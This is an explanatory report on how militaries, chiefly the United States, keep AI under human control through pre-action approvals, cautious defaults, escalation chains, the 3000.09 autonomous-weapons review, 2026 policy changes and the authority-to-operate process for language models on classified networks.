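# High-Assurance AI in Classified and Defence Settings: Mandatory Checks, Cautious Defaults and Human Escalation

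## What high assurance means for AI in defence

In defence, where a mistake can kill people or expose secrets, high assurance means having strong evidence that an AI system does what it should and that people can correct it when it does not. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI to search surveillance video, summarise intelligence, suggest targets and guide weapons, much of it on secret networks. To keep control of these systems, they require checks before the AI acts, set a cautious default for when nobody answers, and fix in advance who decides the hard cases. These measures take time, and delay in war can also kill people.

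### One flagged vehicle

Suppose a drone is circling a road, and software on the ground marks a truck in the video as a hostile rocket launcher. Before anyone may fire, an officer has to look at the picture, compare it with a second source such as radar, and make sure the truck is not beside a hospital. The officer's approval is a gate, meaning a check that must come before a government builds a system, fields it or lets it take a given action.

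Suppose the officer does not answer, because the radio link has failed or another alarm has come in. The designers had to decide beforehand what the software would do. Here it keeps tracking the truck but does not fire. This is a conservative default, the cautious behaviour a system falls back on when approval, data or contact is missing.

If the officer does answer but sees people near the truck who may be civilians, and has no authority to decide such a case, the decision goes to the battalion commander and then, if necessary, to a headquarters with a lawyer on duty. This fixed order of people with increasing authority is the escalation chain. Here "escalation" means passing a decision upwards, not the worsening of a conflict, which is how military writers mostly use the word. Each link needs its own default, because the commander may be out of reach too.

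The officer's check must be passed before each action, so it is repeated for every truck. Other checks took place months earlier and applied to the software as a whole. Engineers put it through test and evaluation, trials showing that a system meets its specification and works in realistic conditions. An authorising official, who accepts the security risk of a computer system, signed an authority to operate, the written permission a system needs before it may run on a government network. Where the need was urgent, a named official could grant a waiver to skip one of these steps.

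The two kinds of gate catch different errors. Trials over thousands of images can show that the software mistakes fuel tankers for launchers when there is snow on the ground, which an officer looking at one truck would probably never notice. The officer, however, may know that a convoy of refugees set out that morning, which no tester could have known. The results of a gate on a system also become outdated after a software update, because the trials tested the previous version.

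In the truck example, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system would act by itself while a person watched and could stop it. Governments have not agreed on how much human involvement to require or what to call it. A comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" as the British wording, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's, and "meaningful human control" as the phrase that 42 states backed in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how long the officer should examine the picture.

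It is also unsettled whether the flagging software is a weapon. American policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that only recommends a target falls outside that definition as long as a person makes the decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Members of the US House of Representatives have instead proposed making the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Under either approach, the truck-flagging software would itself have to pass checks, even if a person decides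 whether to fire.

### Secret networks and outside scrutiny

A classified network is a computer network for information whose release the government judges would harm national security. It is separate from the public internet, and only people with a security clearance and a reason to see the material may use it. American officials group these networks with other sensitive military and intelligence systems as "national security systems", which SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity* describes as the country's most sensitive computer systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

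When a company releases a chatbot to the public, thousands of outsiders test it for free. Researchers publish its mistakes, reporters investigate them, and injured customers can sue. On a classified network, these people cannot run the software, see which tasks it does or read its logs, and an employee who gives them this information may go to prison. Even if the commercial version of the same model has a long public record, that record comes from other tasks and data.

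Much of this secrecy is justified. If the conditions in which target-recognition software fails were published, an adversary could use them to hide launchers. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the checks work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when journalists asked the Pentagon how it was applying its rules on autonomous weapons, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders could therefore read the rule but not learn whether it had ever stopped anything. Scrutiny is left to insiders such as testers, inspectors and cleared members of Congress, most of whom work for the institution they are checking or depend on it for information.

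### When a human check pays

Every gate takes time, so someone has to decide which actions need one. A simple expected-value calculation gives a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *c* the cost of the review and *d* the loss from the delay.

Acting without review carries an expected loss of *pL*. With a reviewer, the errors that slip through still cost *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, and the review adds *c* + *d*. The difference between the two gives the rule: review when

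*pqL* > *c* + *d*.

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 1000 in arbitrary units, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1000 = 10. If the truck is parked and nobody is in danger, *c* + *d* might be 3, and the review is worth doing. If the software, officer and truck are the same but the launcher may fire on friendly troops within a minute, *c* + *d* might be 15, and the review is not worth doing.

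The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and each of them is hard to get. An error rate of 2 per cent measured in trials holds only under similar conditions. If an enemy paints his trucks differently, *p* changes, and the software's users may not find out for weeks.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the reviewer's catch rate, *q*. If a tired officer who has approved two hundred correct flags now catches only one error in ten, *q* is 0.1 and the left side falls to 2. That is less than even the review's low cost of 3, although a human is still formally in the loop and signs every time. Dropping the review is one option, but where time allows, it is better to raise *q* by giving the officer evidence that did not come from the same software.

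People also disagree about *L*, and more testing won't settle the disagreement. They may differ on whether it covers only the people in the truck or also the support that the army loses in the next village and the strain on an alliance. Some would refuse to put a number on a civilian's death, and the laws of war forbid certain attacks regardless of the calculation. Yet the choice of *L* can decide whether a review is worthwhile. At *L* = 300 the left side drops to 3, and even in the case above that favours review more, it only breaks even. At *L* = 10,000 the left side rises to 100, and review is worthwhile in both cases. Anyone in a hurry could justify skipping a review by choosing a low enough *L*, which is a good reason to have someone else set it.

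Official texts describe the same quantities in words. The first American directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, aimed "to minimize the probability (*p*) and consequences (*L*) of failures", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, with the symbols added here. That phrase leaves out the cost of delay, which most of the current argument is about.

### When nobody answers

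The default needs a second rule. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct action, including any harm that it prevents. Acting unapproved brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, while holding brings nothing. So the system should hold if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

With the same *p* and *L*, the left side is 20. The right side is 9.8 if *B* = 10, so the rule is to hold, and 49 if *B* = 50, so the rule is to act. The decision changes from holding to acting at a *B* of about 20.4.

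"Hold" is therefore the cautious choice only where the benefit of acting, *B*, is modest next to the possible loss. *B* is small for a truck that will still be there in an hour. For a ship with a missile thirty seconds away, *B* is the ship and its crew, and waiting for an absent officer is the larger risk. Designers also have to set the default for a whole class of situations before they know the facts of any one of them, and allow for an opponent who learns what it is. An opponent can protect the launcher by jamming the radio if the system holds when it loses contact, but if it acts instead, jamming combined with a decoy could make it fire on the wrong thing.

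The table gives the expected value of each option when the two rules are combined, with *p*, *q* and *L* as before.

| Option | *B* = 10 | *B* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Act without review | −10.2 | 29 |
| Review first, *c* + *d* = 3 | −3.2 | 36 |
| Review first, *c* + *d* = 15 | −15.2 | 24 |

When the benefit is 10, holding is better than even the less burdensome review. If the reviewer misses half the errors, the strike has an expected loss of 10 against an expected gain of 9.8, so it isn't worthwhile even before counting the burden of the review. The first rule only compares reviewing with acting unreviewed. It doesn't show whether the action was worth considering at all, so a mediocre human check may make a poor use of AI look acceptable.

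The table also assumes that the reviewer never blocks a correct action. If a nervous officer instead rejects one correct flag in five, the value of the cheap review at *B* = 50 falls by 9.8, from 36 to 26.2, which is below the 29 for acting without review.

Gates on a system can reduce errors before it is fielded. At an error rate of 2 per cent, 20 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, and the reviewer in the first example catches 10 of them. If trials before fielding led engineers to halve the error rate, they would also prevent 10 errors, without delaying any single decision. They would delay delivery of the software to troops, and the main dispute over current American policy is how long that delay should be.

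### The memorandum of June 2026

President Donald Trump set out that policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25 and its attached guidance, which had sorted uses of AI by risk.

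The policy has four pillars. *Adoption* requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". *Adaptation* means fitting commercial and open-source products from many suppliers to government use, and customising or building systems where security or the mission rules out commercial ones. *Assurance* covers testing and security. It also bars suppliers from disabling or altering a system that forces depend on unless the government approves. *Accountability* forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

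The assurance pillar rests on four words, which the White House defined individually:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The truck-flagging software is reliable if it meets its specified error rate on the roads and in the weather that its makers planned for.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Snow, smoke and enemy camouflage belong here.
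- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. An army that wants the software to look for launchers and ignore tractors must be able to make it do so.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Somebody has to be able to notice that the software is flagging ambulances, and to stop it.

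In the terms of the first rule, reliability and robustness keep *p* low, both in expected conditions and outside them. Controllability concerns what people can do when *p* turns out to be higher than they thought. It does not require anyone to approve actions beforehand, so a system with a human on the loop could satisfy it. Steerability is the most demanding of the four because it concerns what happens inside the system, and engineers' methods for shaping the internal workings of large AI models are still imperfect. The White House told agencies to prioritise research on technologies that enable all four properties, which suggests that officials thought the existing tools were incomplete.

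The definitions use the phrase "as required", but somebody else has to write the requirements. The memorandum sets no acceptable failure rate and describes no test. Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI on these systems. He gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods of testing. He also called for a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

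### A turn to speed, or more of the same

Readers of the memorandum disagreed about it almost at once. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. It notes that the new text keeps the old one's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops its layered reviews before deployment. It also identifies the memorandum's underlying assumption that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". With sequential gates, no unit receives the truck-flagging software until its trials are over, whereas a parallel process lets some units use it during the trials. Those units benefit sooner but are exposed to errors that the trials have yet to find.

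Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was worried about that overlap, and in a letter of 12 June he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if its new weapons rules sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The Biden-era framework had prohibited some uses outright, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that its successor does none of these. Small Wars Journal's staff, who were much less hostile, noted that the accountability pillar has no oversight body or reporting requirement of its own, so enforcement falls to the same commanders and agency heads it binds.

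Two people who had helped to build the earlier policies were calmer. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven and its Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that he did not see "a dramatic break" and that the text put the right emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. Michael Horowitz, who helped to write the Biden administration's policies as a Pentagon official, also found more continuity than change. But in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, he argued that a system of human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to do so. Nguyen rejected the choice between speed and caution and read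 the memorandum as making the two "joint requirements". His paraphrase is firmer than the original, since he wrote of systems that are "severable the moment it goes wrong", while the White House had asked only for the ability to take corrective action as needed.

The two camps mostly focus on different parts of the policy. Horowitz and Shanahan are right that it keeps the principles of human responsibility, testing and the ability to correct a system. The critics have the better case on procedure, because the public text replaced a set of specific checks with deadlines. The memorandum also lacks a rule it needs for when its joint requirements conflict, such as when a model is ready to ship but its trials are not complete.

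Any rule has to come from the documents Trump ordered, and outsiders may see only some of them. One is a classified annex, and the testing methods will be published only "where appropriate". The most closely watched is the revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he was "all for speed", but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". He thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly.

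## The American review of autonomous weapons

Trump told the Pentagon to revise directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ash Carter issued the original in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in the same post in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops receive them for use in operations.

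### Which weapons need approval

The rule is meant for weapons that can pick and attack targets by themselves. Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior officials' approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself into a tank is semi-autonomous if a soldier chose the tank.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. They may select only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and an operator must be able to stop them.
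- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by disabling its electronics.

These weapons skip only the senior review. They still need testing, a legal review and the usual approvals for military equipment.

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and all cyber capabilities, among other things. So it does not require approval for a program that spreads through an enemy's power grid and chooses which substations to shut down, although other rules may apply.

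Whether the directive covers targeting software can depend on whether the software is built into a weapon. If engineers build the truck-flagging software from the earlier example into a weapon, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which has to meet the directive's rules on testing and design. If the same software runs as a standalone program at a headquarters, officials can treat it as something other than a weapon system, and the directive then does not apply, a gap that CSIS wants to close.

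### A loitering munition goes through the flowchart

Suppose the army wants a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. In the original design, an operator watches its video, picks out a rocket launcher and orders the attack, and the munition steers itself into the launcher. This weapon is semi-autonomous, so the flowchart that the Department of Defense published with its review rules leads straight to ordinary development.

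Then the army asks for another mode, because the enemy jams radios. If the link fails, the munition may search a square ten kilometres on a side for up to forty minutes and attack any launcher of one particular model. The munition is autonomous in this mode, because naming a model does not count as selecting a target under the directive's definitions. An operator can select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but a model of tank is not a specific group. A weapon with both kinds of mode needs the senior review even if crews almost never use the autonomous one.

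The munition must go to the senior officials for review because it qualifies for none of the flowchart's four exemptions. No earlier approval covers it, it is not defending a base or a crewed vehicle, it is not protecting an uncrewed vehicle, and its warhead is lethal.

Whether a weapon needs review depends on how the army intends to use it as well as on how it works. If the army bought the same munition only to shoot down drones attacking a base, with an operator watching who could stop it, the munition would be exempt from review. A commander would then need specific approval to send it out to hunt launchers.

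Formal development begins fairly late, at Milestone B in the largest programmes, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and after a preliminary design review in others. Horowitz, who was then in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, as Breaking Defense reported. Engineers could therefore build and fly an early version of the search mode before any senior official had approved it. They could not give the prototype to troops for combat use, because that counts as fielding.

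### What the officials have to see

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
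| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy countermeasures | Trials have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

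All three officials must approve at each gate, so any one of them can stop the munition. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them. At the earlier gate, the officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. This conservative default is built into the weapon, so if the link is still down when the forty minutes are up, the munition must stop searching.

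The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. Testing has to meet "a sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of a wrong attack, and the under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds. A strict threshold would require many trials. If the true rate of wrong attacks is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials without a wrong attack, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. Few armies could afford to fire that many munitions, so most of the trials would have to be simulations or flights without a warhead.

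The army may need both approvals again if it retrains the software to find another type of launcher, or moves the munition from the desert to a city. It must get them if the new version differs "substantially" from what the officials approved, while smaller changes need only further tests. The directive does not define "substantially", and a service or agency must ask before the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review. Pentagon guidance is supposed to make programmes document any claim that a weapon is exempt, but the organisation that wants the weapon still decides first whether it needs review.

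The officials have no deadline for answering, and nobody may develop or field the munition until they approve. The process therefore holds a weapon back by default, however useful it might be. But any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in "cases of urgent military need".

The waiver lifts the senior review but leaves the rest of the directive in force. The rules on testing and the services' duty to carry out legal reviews are in a separate section, so a munition with a waiver still needs both, but senior officials no longer have to look at the results before troops get the weapon. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a review afterwards, so a munition that the army rushed to one front could stay in service for years under a single waiver.

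### Judgement without a human in the loop

Both gates require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper, which describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

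Judgement in this sense covers broad decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon. It does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each attack. For the munition in search mode, a commander decides where the square goes, how long the search lasts and which model of launcher to attack. The software then picks the individual target, and nobody can stop the attack if the radio is not working.

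The value of that earlier decision depends on the place. If the square covers desert where only launchers drive, choosing the square comes close to choosing the target. If it covers the edge of a town, the commander cannot know what will drive past in the thirty-fifth minute. The directive deals with this through limits on time and area and a duty to account for non-targets. Officials can check these much more easily than whether judgement was "appropriate".

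The main military reason for not requiring a human in the loop is that communication links can fail. A rule that a person must approve every attack would forbid the search mode, which exists for when no person can contact the munition. The US government has also argued, in another paper from 2018, that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of some weapons, but testers would have to check it for each one.

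In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong as a description of the text, which includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. This procedure would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every attack. The official may have been describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

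### What is known of its use

In 2019, seven years after Carter issued the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Most weapons with autonomous functions may really have been semi-autonomous or defensive. Manufacturers may have left out autonomous modes to avoid the review, which would mean it influenced designs without ever being held. Or the services may have applied the term "semi-autonomous" loosely. Outsiders have no list of borderline cases with which to tell these explanations apart.

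Less information is available about the period since then, because officials do not discuss individual reviews. Yet the question was becoming more pressing, as Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, which covered a new drone programme that might have this effect. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

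Congress has meanwhile written itself a right to know more. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions from successive defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set policy for the armed forces:

- The act for 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report to those committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
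- The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

If the Pentagon is complying with the laws, some members of Congress now know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon and whether a deputy secretary has ever waived it. The laws do not require the Pentagon to tell the public. A notice does not give Congress a veto, but the committees could respond to a waiver they disliked with questions, hearings or cuts to the weapon's budget.

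### A vague standard, and a slow one

Critics think the directive requires too little. A standard of "appropriate" judgement is hard to fail, since the officials who apply it also decide what is appropriate, and a deputy secretary can waive their review in urgent cases. Secrecy also hides how strict those officials have been. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of an AI company's limits on autonomous weapons as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. However, that dispute was about a contract and does not show how officials have applied the directive to any weapon.

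Defenders of the directive answer that a fixed rule would be wrong for most weapons. A ship's gun shooting at missiles and a munition searching for targets over a town need different kinds of human involvement, and a rule strict enough for the munition could stop the gun from firing in time to save the ship. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology. Defenders also point out that the directive leaves responsibility with people, since anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

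The same wording makes the text both flexible and vague, so it matters who checks how officials use it. A commander's accountability is a partial check, because it works only after the attack and only if investigators can find out what happened. If a munition hits a bus because its software mistook the roof rack for launch tubes, the commander who drew the square may have followed every rule. The testers, the manufacturer and the three officials who approved the weapon had more influence over that mistake than anyone at the front.

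Critics say that reviews keep useful weapons from troops. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), Hegseth's new command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. That may be true of Pentagon buying in general, but there is little public evidence that this review is to blame. If no weapon had needed the review by 2019, it cannot have delayed any in its first seven years, except by deterring developers from submitting designs. For the years since, the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing how many weapons it reviewed and how long each review took, which would not reveal how any of them works.

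The directive is also less cautious than either camp tends to suggest. Its definition of failure requires officials to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Officials therefore have to weigh a weapon's benefit, *B* in the earlier calculation, as well as the probability and size of the loss. They could approve the munition even if they expected it to make mistakes.

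### The revision that was due in September

The 3 September deadline for a new version of the directive, which the White House wants the Pentagon to review every year, passed without a public text. In late September the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was still revising the directive. Tan Jingjing (2026) summarised that report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* and wrote that the government had not yet published a new version. No release had come to light by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one, and any changes are unknown.

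A new version could exist without the public knowing, because the law requires notice only to the defence committees and the Pentagon has published earlier versions by choice.

The same *Washington Post* report hints at what officials may want. During United Nations talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards from a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's account also lists the removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account, and notes that parts of the 2023 directive resemble the deleted passages.

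The resemblance is real for reliability, one of the Pentagon's own principles for AI. It is weaker for the review of targets, because the directive never required a person to check each target an autonomous weapon selects. Governments also often refuse to commit by treaty to what they already do at home, because they can change a national policy on their own. The talks are therefore weak evidence about the revision.

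In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego raised a danger that neither side of the speed debate had said much about. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and a host country might withdraw these if a hastily fielded weapon killed its civilians or soldiers. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident, for example by using a decoy to lure the munition towards an allied convoy. Testing against ordinary mistakes would not be enough, because the error rate would depend on how hard the enemy was trying to raise it. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their soil.

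Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to care about the reliability of its weapons. That trust is more reasonable when failures hurt the unit firing the weapon than when they hurt people who have no say in buying it. Others wanted a narrow revision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

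### The Senate's rules for 2027

While the Pentagon worked on its revision, senators tried to put parts of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules for autonomous weapons cover human supervision, a means to stop a system, fail-safes, records of target selection and a repository of incidents.

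Two of these would mostly confirm what the directive already contains. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a system off, and a fail-safe that makes a weapon break off or request input if it cannot keep within its limits. Putting these requirements into law would still matter, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but only Congress can change a statute.

Requiring supervision could be a much larger change, depending on what counts as supervising. A law that required someone to watch the weapon throughout the attack would forbid the munition's search mode, which starts when the link fails. The law would add almost nothing if a commander could comply by setting the square and the time limit beforehand.

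Records of target selection would help most after a mistake. Investigators of the attack on the bus would want the camera image, the software version, and the basis for classifying the bus as a launcher. The directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it does not explicitly require weapons to record each selection. Such a requirement would be difficult to meet because a loitering munition destroys itself and a jammed one cannot transmit. Engineers might have to store the record in a part that survives the explosion, or accept that some attacks will leave no record.

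A repository of incidents would reveal failures too rare for any single unit to notice. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 flights and each of 40 units flies it 50 times. Each unit can expect 0.05 wrong attacks, so most will see none and conclude that the weapon is safe. Together the units fly it 2,000 times and can expect two wrong attacks. Only someone who collects reports from all the units could see the pattern, and the directive's monitoring rules do not create such a collection.

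The wider bill has the same weakness as the directive. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgement would involve. It would also restrict AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. That is a reason to keep technical details out of the statute, but a weaker reason to leave out supervision or record-keeping, which will matter whatever the software can do.

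The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and the committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final act for 2027 includes them. The three earlier provisions require notices or reports but set no standard that a weapon must meet. If the final act kept the incident reports but dropped supervision and fail-safes, it would continue that pattern, and Congress would learn more about accidents without having set rules to prevent them.

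### Fewer testers and a new command

Both the directive and the Senate's rules depend on people who can test weapons and are free to report bad results. The Pentagon's main independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic trials, judges whether the weapons in its remit have met them and approves test plans for the largest programmes. It also decides how much new testing a software change needs and has a seat on the working group that supports the senior officials.

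In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). He justified the cut by saying that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require. The directive's duties did not change. The services must still test their autonomous weapons with or without the office's oversight, so the munition would still be tested. But the cut reduced the capacity to have someone other than the buyer check the tests, at a time when the Pentagon wanted to field more autonomous weapons and update their software more often.

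The pressure to field autonomous weapons is also gaining organisational support. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put a range of uncrewed systems, along with software for autonomy and swarming, under one manager. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described as a way to combine and strengthen the military's drone operations.

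The plan has a tight timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is based on a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander, and the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operating capability. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

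Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" so that it can speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. The current directive requires the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to test autonomous weapons and submit them for review. Special Operations Command is named because it buys equipment as well as using it, while other combatant commands appear only as users. Weapons that the new command developed would still need the two approvals, but unless the Pentagon adds the command to the directive's list, its commander would have no stated duty to test them or submit them for review.

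## How a language model is approved for a classified network

A language model that summarises intelligence reports needs a permission called an authority to operate (ATO) before it may run on a government network. Like most military AI, it is not a weapon, so the senior review of autonomous weapons does not apply to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, wrote the procedure for getting an ATO, and the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies it to the department's computers.

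A military headquarters might want to put a commercial language model on a secret network so that its analysts can ask questions about several years of intelligence reports. The model would search the reports and write short answers with references. An authorization to operate (ATO) covers particular people using a system for a particular mission, so it isn't enough that the supplier already sells the model to the public or that another unit may already have an ATO for it.

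### From the supplier to the secret network

The headquarters first has to find an authorising official who is responsible for this kind of system and has time to consider it. *Outpaced* (2026), Carroll's study of the approval process, written for a Georgetown University research centre, found that no central directory lists these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, for fields such as aircraft, finance and logistics, and at least one Pentagon programme faced a backlog of more than a year. These obstacles give teams a reason to look for the official who seems to require the least paperwork, which weakens the approval process before anyone has examined the model.

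The team then rates the system by the harm that would result if someone read information they should not see, if someone altered it, or if the system stopped working. A leak of the headquarters' reports could expose the people who supplied the information, so the harm would be high. If the model were unavailable for a day, analysts would have to read the reports themselves, which is a much smaller harm. These ratings determine how much protection the system needs.

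To provide that protection, the team selects controls, which are security requirements such as encrypting stored documents or limiting who can log in as an administrator. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. Hosting the model on a government-approved platform can save a lot of work, because the platform may already meet over 80 per cent of the required controls. The headquarters must still decide which documents the model may search, who may change its standing instructions, and how engineers check the model's files for tampering before loading them.

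Once the controls are in place, an assessor from outside the team examines the evidence, interviews staff and checks that the system matches its paperwork. The quality of this work varies. Carroll describes assessments ranging from a telephone call to a physical audit, and assessors who asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service. Language models are harder to assess because the supplier can't point to the part of the program that produced a given answer. The answer comes from billions of numbers set during training. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon is making AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff. It will still take time for new skills to reach the people who do these assessments.

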